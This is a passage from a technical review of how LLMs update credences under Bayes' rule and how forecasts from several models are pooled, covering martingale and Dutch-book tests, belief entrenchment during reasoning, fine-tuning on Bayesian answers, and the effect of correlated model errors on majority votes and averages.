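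Neither verdict is right for both communities, since the vaccine works in one and not in the other. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides therefore also consider a case with a single right answer, in which both communities see 60% of severe cases among the unvaccinated and the vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease. An average case adds about 0.17 to the log-odds that the vaccine works by Community 1's standard, but subtracts about 0.17 by Community 2's. Community 2 counts each vaccinated case 16 to 1 against the vaccine and each unvaccinated case about 5 to 1 for it. If the communities had equal influence and shared only beliefs, the two changes would nearly cancel, as in the earlier averaging example, and the average log-odds would fall by only about 0.002 with each new case.

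Sharing interpretations breaks the deadlock, but the conclusion agents reach depends on whose interpretation spreads. If Community 1 has 90% of the influence over interpretations, both communities learn that the vaccine works, even if Community 2 has 90% of the influence over beliefs. If these shares are reversed, both reject the vaccine, although they would have accepted it if they had shared only beliefs. When every agent's interpretation of the true hypothesis already matches its own data, sharing interpretations can't improve the outcome and may worsen it, because one shared interpretation can't fit data that differ from place to place.

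Agents may never settle on one of two hypotheses, however much evidence they see. If each agent starts out assigning every signal the same probability under both hypotheses, each signal multiplies its credences in both by the same factor, and pooling only averages the agents' existing log-odds between them. The relative odds therefore settle at a weighted geometric average of the agents' original odds, regardless of the evidence. For example, if no agent initially considers either hypothesis more than three times as probable as the other, no agent ever will. Hypotheses can also tie on group confidence even though they predict different signals, and in that case the theorem doesn't determine what the group will believe.

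The model's main weakness, as Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides recognise, is that it strictly separates interpretations from data. People and software may well revise their standard if they keep seeing cases that contradict it.

### Measuring how a language model reads a document

The model is relevant to LLM agents because they share readings whenever they argue about what a document shows. But none of these four works tests whether different language models assign different likelihood ratios to the same document, and that can't be determined from the theory.

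A researcher could estimate the ratio by asking a model for its credence with and without the document, converting both to odds, and dividing the first by the second. Odds are necessary because a move from 0.2 to 0.43 and a move from 0.8 to 0.92 both reflect a ratio of about 3, although the first is nearly twice as large. The document should also be new to every model. If a model was trained on it, its credence without the document may already reflect that evidence, and the model would then seem to give the document too little weight.

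## Whether a single language model updates by Bayes' rule

The change in a model's odds after it reads a document equals a likelihood ratio only if the model updates by Bayes' rule. It is hard to check whether a model does so, because nobody has written down its prior, so there is no correct posterior to compare with its answers. Researchers instead test whether the model's credences are consistent with one another.

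### Tests that don't require a known prior

The most direct test is to elicit a model's prior, likelihoods and posterior separately and check whether they fit Bayes' rule. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a machine fault, 0.9 to an alarm if there is a fault, and 0.3 to an alarm if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so an alarm should raise the odds of a fault from 1/4 to 3/4, and the probability to about 0.43. If the model reports 0.6 instead, its four numbers are inconsistent with Bayes' rule, though the test doesn't show which of them is wrong.

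Another test uses the martingale condition, which every Bayesian agent's credence satisfies. A model fails the test if its credence drifts in one direction, on average, without new evidence. Researchers have also used martingales to describe debate among copies of a model, but there the martingale describes how the group's answers change between rounds.

Inconsistent credences can also expose an agent to a sure loss. In this argument, an agent's credence in a claim is the price at which it would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. An agent that gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation would pay 1.10 for the two tickets and get back 1, since exactly one of them pays out. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and an agent is open to one only if its credences break the rules of probability.

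A model could pass all these tests and still be badly wrong about the world.

### Drift, forgetting and small updates

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Many had suggested that it was a form of Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with data whose order doesn't matter, such as the results of patients in a drug trial. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that an agent treats the order as irrelevant exactly when its predictions match those of a Bayesian with some prior over the underlying rate. Such an agent must also satisfy

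$$P(Z_{n+1}=z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n) = P(Z_{n+k}=z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

so its prediction for the next patient must equal its prediction for any later one.

Suppose a model has seen results for 50 of 100 patients and gives the next a 60% chance of recovery. It could generate results for patients 51 to 99 and then predict patient 100. Any single set of generated results might change its prediction, but under Bayes' rule the average over many sets must stay at 60%. If the average rises to 70%, the model has become more confident because of results it generated itself.

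Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on simple artificial data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models satisfied the condition over short runs of invented data, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also didn't shrink as a Bayesian's would with more data. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, though all four models they tested are now several generations old.

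A year later, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They tested small open models, both base models, trained only to predict text, and instruct models, trained further to follow instructions. Every model began with a bias towards heads. When a prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, the base models mostly ignored it and gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Including example flips in the prompt worked better. Three flips improved the predictions noticeably, although even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's actual probability of heads.

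Gupta and colleagues then showed the models 100 flips from a coin whose chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. They compared the models' predictions with a Bayesian update on a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, modified so that old flips fade. Each new flip first multiplies both counts by a discount $\gamma$, then adds 1 to *a* for heads or to *b* for tails. With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting values were lower:

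| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The discount has a large effect, although Gupta and colleagues call it slight. The combined weight of all past flips cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is about eight flips for the base Llama model and fewer than two for the instruct version. Without its initial bias, the instruct version would give heads a probability of 0.94 after a tail followed by three heads, and 0.44 after three heads followed by a tail. Giving older flips less weight is reasonable if the coin might change, as this one did, but a limit of two flips is hard to justify.

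Forgetting is a different fault from drift, because a forgetful model can still satisfy the martingale condition. If a model's credence in heads is $p$ and each flip moves that credence a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards 1 (heads) or 0 (tails), the expected change is $p\,\eta(1-p) - (1-p)\,\eta p = 0$, even though the model's final credence depends on the order of the flips.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared priors, likelihoods and posteriors directly. In one of their examples, the model gives probabilities to the statements "My favourite author is William Shakespeare" and "My favourite author is Jane Austen", with and without the earlier remark "I prefer reading social observers". In a separate run, it gives the probability of that remark after each author's name. For authors $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$,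 Bayes' rule requires

$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

The left side is the update the model makes, and the right side is the update it should make. The "Bayesian Coherence Coefficient" is the correlation between the two over 6,460 comparisons.

All the models were base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. Their coefficients ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5, and had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would score 1. The slope of actual against required updates was below 0.5 for every model that Imran and colleagues tabulate. At the highest of those slopes, 0.48, a signal of accuracy 0.7 would move a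 model from 0.5 to 0.60 instead of 0.70. The model with that slope moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

Some of this underreaction may come from measurement error, because the likelihoods are probabilities of particular phrases, and noise in them would flatten the slope. Imran and colleagues also found that models underreacted most to the least probable phrases.

Gupta and colleagues saw no clear benefit from size, even though both studies included Pythia, a family of models that differ mainly in size. The results are compatible because the coin test scores how far a prediction is from the right number. In Imran and colleagues' results, larger Pythia models were better at updating in the right direction, but not much better at updating by enough. Between the smallest and largest models listed, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.68, but the slope rose only from 0.34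 to 0.40.

### Credences that move without new evidence

Developers now usually let models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a credence more chances to move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured whether the direction of these movements was predictable. For many questions, they recorded a model's credence before and after a step of reasoning and fitted the line

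$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{before}}$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. A Bayesian's score should be 0 on average. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, the gap between credences that start at 0.2 and 0.8 grows on average from 0.60 to 0.66 in one step.

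They tested five chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, and one reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, which its developer trained to reason at length before answering. The questions concerned future events, opinions posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and whether a conference would accept a paper. When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. Asking the models to think critically barely changed the average score across all setups, which was 0.072 with the request and 0.075 without it.

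GPT-4o estimated each credence from the model's text. Its estimates correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, so they contained some error. That error is unlikely to have produced the positive scores, because if GPT-4o overestimates a starting credence, the change that follows looks lower than it was, which lowers the score.

A positive score may reflect a useful correction rather than stubbornness. If claims that a model first puts at 0.6 come true 80% of the time, moving to 0.8 would be an improvement. But He and colleagues found that setups with scores further from 0 produced less accurate forecasts, as measured by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25. Setups with a Martingale Score near 0 did slightly better than 0.25, while those near 0.04 did worse. This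 supports their interpretation of the score for forecasting, but they didn't establish the same link with accuracy for decisions about papers.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *From Drift to Coherence* that answering the same question repeatedly can also change a model's credence. They asked two instruct models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to write a sequence of answers to one multiple-choice question, and measured the probability of each option before every answer. In their main illustration, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They suggest that the accumulated answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty.

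Two methods each reduced the early drift, and combining them worked best. One was to ask the question several times in separate conversations and put those answers in the prompt as "seeds". The other was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched those it would reach a few answers later.

But a stable credence may still be inaccurate or poorly calibrated. On a commonsense test, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long sequence without seeds. With five seeds, accuracy returned to 78%, but the calibration error (the typical gap between a model's credence and how often it is right) was 0.20, compared with 0.11 for a single answer. Adding the extra training to the seeds lowered the error to 0.07. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the martingale condition is necessary for Bayesian updating but doesn't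 guarantee calibration. For example, a model that was always certain of option A would satisfy the condition.

### When the model can work out the answer

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports the most favourable results. Filbry and colleagues first looked for Dutch books in forecasts about real events, using questions from the public test ForecastBench. One question asked whether the film *Spider-Man: Beyond the Spider-Verse* would get a rating of 95% or higher on Rotten Tomatoes. A model shouldn't give that a higher probability than a rating of 90% or higher. Suppose it gave the first a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.2, and traded at those prices tickets that pay 1 if the event happens. Someone could sell it the first ticket and buy the second from it, and it would lose at least 0.1 whatever the rating. Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities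 of exhaustive alternatives added up to 1, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability.

When the models answered related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book in almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered the same questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models can evidently apply the rules to numbers already in the conversation, but this makes later answers consistent with the first one, which may itself have been arbitrary.

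Filbry and colleagues then tested updating. In ProteinWorld, a game they invented, a model must identify which of eight fictional proteins it has been given, using up to six experiments. The prompt gives the prior and all the probabilities needed to calculate the likelihoods, so there is a correct posterior. In a version of Twenty Questions about animals, they instead calculated the posterior from the model's own judgments of how well each animal fitted each answer.

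Five models from several developers all updated poorly when they answered without reasoning first. By the end of both games, they gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian player did. Three of the models could also reason before answering, and they updated much better when they did. Their posteriors in the simple version of ProteinWorld were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian player. In Twenty Questions, that model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

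In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the likelihoods had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation, but it could not run one and sometimes made up results. Once it could write and run Python code, it matched the Bayesian player.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones, but the tests used different models and tasks.

| Work | Models | Reasoning before answering | Source of the evidence |
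|---|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | No | Data the model invented |
| Gupta and colleagues | Small base and instruct models | No | Coin flips in the prompt |
| Imran and colleagues | Base models up to 15 billion parameters | No | Short remarks |
| He and colleagues | Five chat models and one reasoning model | Yes | The model's own reasoning |
| Kim and colleagues | Two small instruct models | No | The model's own earlier answers |
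| Filbry and colleagues | Chat and reasoning models | Both | Experiments and answers to questions |

A model can learn from coin flips that a researcher supplies and still drift when it generates the data itself, because a small bias in one generated result affects the next.

Reasoning helped in ProteinWorld because the prompt contained everything needed for a calculation. When a model reasons about an opinion or a future event, it isn't told how strong each argument is, and it may mainly generate arguments that support its first answer. Training a model to reason may reduce that tendency without removing it. With no special prompt, DeepSeek R1 had lower Martingale Scores than DeepSeek V3, a chat model from the same developer, on all three topics (0.02, 0.05 and 0.07 against 0.03, 0.12 and 0.10). He and colleagues caution that they didn't study reasoning models systematically.

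Filbry and colleagues have therefore shown that current reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule to stated probabilities, a substantial change from 2024. This does not establish whether such models assign sensible likelihoods to ordinary evidence, which is where agents in a network are most likely to differ.

### Training a model on Bayesian answers

Developers can also train a model to update better without writing out a calculation. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user gives each feature a fixed weight that the model doesn't know. An exact Bayesian program can infer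 those weights from the user's choices.

Two members of the team, Linlu Qiu and Tal Linzen, had already worked with other researchers to train one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the program's recommendations and another on the flights users preferred. The first copy agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model agreed about a third of the time, which is what random guessing would achieve.

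The program's guesses always reflect the evidence so far, but a user's choice in an early round may depend on preferences that no evidence has yet revealed. This may be why training on the guesses worked better than training on the truth. The comparison somewhat favours the copy trained on the guesses, since its score measures agreement with the program that produced them. Even so, its mistakes were more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy. Changing the order of earlier rounds made no significant difference to either copy, whereas the coin experiment showed forgetting.

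Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for beliefs inside the models. They could estimate the program's belief about a user's preferences from the activity in the middle layers of both trained copies. They then altered this activity to represent a different belief, and tested whether each copy's recommendations changed when the new belief required it and stayed the same when it didn't. The copy trained on the program scored 77% and the other copy 52%, where guessing would score 50%.

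Finally, they used the exact program to choose a flight based on the belief they had decoded from each model. This raised the first copy's agreement by only two percentage points, to 86%, but the second copy's by nine, to 78%. The first copy therefore used nearly all the information they could find in its beliefs, and its remaining errors came mainly from errors in those beliefs.

This is good evidence that training can teach a model to do something close to Bayesian updating on one task. The main results come from one 9-billion-parameter model, though two others showed the same pattern. Tsvilodub and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends beyond inferring preferences. Building a training set of this kind also requires a program that already has the correct answer, and nobody has such a program for most of the claims that agents discuss.

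### Keeping the credence outside the model

Another approach is to stop relying on the model to do the update. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, store each agent's credence as a pair of counts outside the language model. One call to the model turns the agent's credence into a spoken opinion. Another reads what a different agent has said and returns a number $e$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly it supports the claim. Ordinary code then updates the counts:

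$$a \leftarrow a_0 + \gamma(a-a_0) + e, \qquad b \leftarrow b_0 + \gamma(b-b_0) + (1-e)$$

The credence is $a/(a+b)$. The sum of the starting counts, $\kappa = a_0+b_0$, sets how stubborn the agent is, as $s$ does in the biased-coin example. An agent that starts at 0.5 and hears a message with $e = 0.9$ moves to 0.63 if $\kappa = 2$, but only to 0.51 if $\kappa = 32$.

Akbar and colleagues tested the design with 20 agents discussing an invented policy, using GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in turn. They correctly ranked the agents' stubbornness settings from how the agents responded to one another's opinions, but their estimates of the values were too low, at 25 to 30 for agents set to 32.

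Recording every update also revealed a bias in how the models expressed and read opinions. The numbers extracted from messages correlated at 0.94 or more with the speakers' credences, but a correlation that high can coexist with a consistent lean in one direction. When Akbar and colleagues made every agent easy to persuade, the group should have settled near its average starting credence of 0.50. It did with GPT-5.4, and came fairly close with GPT-5.4 mini, at 0.44. But it settled at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout, because small misreadings accumulated until they determined the group's opinion. Correcting each model's tendency to report overconfident numbers had not removed the lean.

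Despite its name, the layer doesn't perform exact Bayesian updating. Akbar and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.7, so the evidence fades but the starting counts don't, and all the messages an agent has received together weigh at most $1/(1-0.7)$, or about 3.3 messages. An agent with $\kappa = 16$ that started at 0.1 would never get past 0.26, even if every message it received had $e = 1$. They made the evidence fade because they wanted to simulate people who go on disagreeing, and with $\gamma = 1$ the same agents came close to consensus.

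A system meant to find the truth would need to set $\gamma$ to 1 for a fixed claim. It would also need to recognize repeated evidence, because the layer counts every message as new, even if the speaker is repeating what the listener told it. So an explicit layer can guarantee the arithmetic of an update, but it still relies on a language model to estimate how much evidence a message provides.

### What a model's prior could be

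These results leave several possible meanings for a model's "prior". One is a single credence in a claim across all conversations. The Dutch books that Filbry and colleagues found between conversations count against this meaning, because no single probability function fits all the answers. Such answers might still guide behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that an agent can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities. A probability that a model states can therefore predict what the model will do without being part of a coherent prior.

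One could also average over prompts. Filbry and colleagues cite a finding by Chlon and colleagues (2026) that language models are Bayesian only on average across orderings of the material in the prompt. But even if the model updates correctly under each prompt, the average of its credences across prompts generally won't obey Bayes' rule, just as a simple average of several agents' credences doesn't.

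The most useful definition of a prior is narrower. It is the credence of one model with a particular text in its context, before the next piece of evidence arrives. Copies of a model with different prompts can therefore have different priors, so they can disagree even if neither has seen evidence the other lacks. Within a single conversation, the better reasoning models come close to using such a prior as a Bayesian would, especially if the prompt states it explicitly.

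## Pooling the forecasts of several models

Models given the same question often report different credences, but anyone who has to act on them usually needs one number. The two best-known rules for combining credences into one number average either the probabilities or, for a yes-or-no claim, the log-odds. Convex pooling instead keeps the whole range of credences.

### Two ways to average

Suppose $n$ agents have probability functions $P_1, \dots, P_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that add up to 1. For each possible outcome $x$, the linear and geometric pools are

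$$P_{\text{lin}}(x) = \sum_i w_i P_i(x), \qquad P_{\text{geo}}(x) = \frac{\prod_i P_i(x)^{w_i}}{\sum_y \prod_i P_i(y)^{w_i}}$$

The denominator is the sum of the products for all outcomes, so the pooled probabilities sum to 1. With equal weights, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 give a linear pool of 0.75 and a geometric pool of 0.79.

Linear pooling agrees with marginal probabilities, which means that merging some outcomes into one doesn't change the pooled probabilities of the other outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew show in *Opinion Pooling* (2025) that geometric pooling lacks this property. In their example, two forecasters both give a dry day a probability of 1/2. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other reverses these. The geometric pool for a dry day is 0.51 if the forecasts are pooled over all three outcomes, but 0.50 if the two kinds of rain are merged first. The linear pool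 is 0.50 both times.

The advantage of geometric pooling is that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter. In the earlier example, where members at 0.2 and 0.8 saw a favourable signal, the linear pool was 0.64 or 0.70, depending on the order. The geometric pool is 0.70 in either order, because the signal adds the same amount to each member's log-odds and therefore to their average.

No pooling rule has every attractive property. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem that, with at least three possible outcomes, only linear pooling both preserves agreement about each claim and makes the group's credence in a claim depend solely on the members' credences in that claim. (With two outcomes, geometric pooling also qualifies.) By another theorem, linear pooling is guaranteed to give the same result whether members update before or after pooling only if one member has all the weight. A rule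 with all these properties would therefore have to ignore every member but one.

Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that a group always needs to get the same result whether it pools or updates first. Updating a linear pool shifts weight towards the members who thought the evidence more likely, and they arguably deserve the extra weight because they predicted better. In the example above, the members gave the favourable signal probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. Using those numbers as the new weights makes the weighted average of their updated credences 0.70, the same as pooling first.

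### Correcting for separate evidence

Linear and geometric pooling don't account for where the credences came from. Suppose two agents each start with a credence of 0.5 and see a signal that raises it to 0.8, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the signals are independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16, and the pooled credence should be 0.94. If both agents saw the same signal, the pooled credence should stay at 0.8. Both pooling methods give 0.8 in either case.

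Forecasters often correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the pooled credence further from the middle. One version multiplies the average log-odds by a factor $a$:

$$\ell_{\text{pool}} = a \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i$$

For the two agents, $a = 1$ is right if they share all their evidence and $a = 2$ is right if they share none. If their evidence partly overlaps, the best value is usually between 1 and 2. For example, $a = 1.5$ gives a pooled forecast of 0.89.

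Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, trace two reasons for extremizing to earlier research on human forecasters: each forecaster has only part of the available information, and probabilities can't go beyond 0 or 1. A forecaster who should say 0.99 has much more room to err downwards than upwards, so noise pulls the average towards the middle. Averaging calibrated forecasts can also produce a miscalibrated one. The two agents with independent signals are each calibrated, but when both say 0.8, their average is 0.8 while the claim is true 94% of the time.

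The formula assumes that the agents started at 0.5. If they started at 0.1 and independent signals moved both to 0.3, their combined evidence supports a credence of 0.62. Doubling their average log-odds would instead lower the pool to 0.16. The correction should move the pool away from the agents' common starting point, which may be unknown for a set of language models. Extremizing also makes the pooled forecast worse if the models are already overconfident.

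### Majority votes and correlated errors

When agents report only a choice, the simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. The Condorcet jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician, says that if an odd number $n$ of voters are each right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

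Five voters with an accuracy of 70% are right 84% of the time as a group, and this rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, the group's accuracy instead falls toward 0% as it grows. Five voters with an accuracy of 40% are right only 32% of the time as a group.

Pooling helps much less when the models' errors are correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combines three classifiers that label speakers at council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time, so the correlation can't have been weak, although the paper attributes the result to weak correlation.

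The effect on an average is easy to calculate. If $n$ estimates have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

Independent estimates would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the correlated group is equivalent to a smaller independent one, of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

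Ten estimates with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ are worth 1.8 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and adding more can never raise this above $1/\rho = 2$. These figures overstate the value of a large group if its members share a bias, because averaging reduces only the random part of the error.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number to approximate the accuracy of a vote. By that approximation, ten voters who are each right 70% of the time and have a correlation of 0.5 are right about 72% of the time as a group, compared with 90% if they were independent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) assumes that each voter has a hidden score and errs when the score passes a threshold, and derives a limit on the accuracy of very large groups. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of voters who are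 each right 70% of the time would be right only 77% of the time as a group.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On a set with more options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

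More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions may partly explain this. Better models make fewer careless mistakes, so a larger share of their remaining errors may be on questions with a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. One exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of the two best models it tested, compared with an average of 0.90 among the weaker models. But the 0.12 figure comes from a single pair of models on 62 tasks.

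Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used the other models' mistakes to estimate how often a pair would choose the same wrong answer by chance, which accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found more shared errors than chance would produce. To see whether a developer could predict these errors from unrelated text, they measured how much a compression program saved by processing each pair's writing together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average score for shared errors was 0.17 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 among those with the least similar. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference on its own. The relationship between similar writing and shared errors was fairly weak, but it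 could help a developer choose models for a task that has no answer key.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated the effective number of independent votes among nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best model and an estimated 94% for independent voters. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated weighting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

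Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. If the annotators were mistaken or a sentence was ambiguous, models that agreed on a defensible reading would all be marked wrong, which would raise the measured correlation. But models' errors were also correlated on a test with less disputable answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

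In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so the three forecasts together carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors.

The 0.77 correlation doesn't show that the models share that much faulty reasoning, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that always forecast about 0.5 would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if nobody could have predicted the events. But all three models overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts can't remove that shared bias.

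### Pooled forecasts against the best single model

For forecasts scored by squared error, there is an exact relation between the error of an equal-weight average and the errors of its members. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give it as

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it happens after forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9, the members' average squared error is 0.085 and the spread term is 0.0225, so the pool's error is 0.0625. An average can therefore never do worse than its typical member. It can easily do worse than its best member, though, and in this example it does, because the forecast of 0.9 had an error of only 0.01. Adding a wildly different forecaster won't necessarily help either, since its own errors may increase the first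 term by more than the second.

Aitchison and colleagues at Mantic, a forecasting company, tested the permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third on its own but was the hardest to replace. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the two made similar forecasts and could replace each other. These differences are small, and the team chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, without confidence intervals.

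Peng and colleagues set a harder test, in which two weaker models had to match the best model in their group without using its forecasts. They arranged 70 forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups. For each pair, they learned weights from half of the data and tested them on the other half.

| Rule for combining a pair | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the best model | Share of all 1,121 pairs that did so |
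|---|---|---|
| Learned linear weights | 11 of 16 | 28% |
| Learned log-odds weights | 8 of 16 | 7% |
| Simple average | 8 of 16 | 6% |

The middle column makes pooling look better than it would be in practice, because it uses the most successful pair in each group, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. The results for learned weights may also be inflated, because Peng and colleagues split the data by sub-question, so related parts of one question could appear in both halves. With learned linear weights, pooling up to five models was only slightly better than pooling two. Those weights worked especially well on financial questions, where even the best single models were only slightly better than always answering 50%.

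*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, in which simple pooling mostly failed to improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Gemini's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes. A pool of all 20 models, a pool of the top three, and a pool that included human experts all did worse. Only Gemini paired with GPT-5 Mini did better, at 0.77, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

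*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested whether weights learned from past questions would carry over to new ones. Fifteen models without internet access answered 94 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. All the questions had resolved after the models' training data ended. The simple average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. A logistic regression, trained on 160 earlier questions to weight the models, scored 0.241. It tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', regardless of their accuracy.

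Douven concludes that the regression exploited differences between the models' errors, but part of the improvement may have come from making less extreme forecasts. He also found a simple two-model formula that scored 0.243, nearly as well as the regression. It applies the logistic function to Gemini Pro's probability minus Claude Haiku's. Because that difference lies between −1 and 1, the formula's forecasts always lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Any rule that stayed so close to 0.5 would have avoided the heavy penalties that the overconfident average incurred.

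### Comparisons with human forecasters

In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 people, but with so few questions, the test could have missed a considerable difference. Douven's models did much worse than human traders. On his original set of 208 questions, the models' average had about twice the Brier score of the Manifold market, even when he used market prices from August 2025, when the most recent training data ended.

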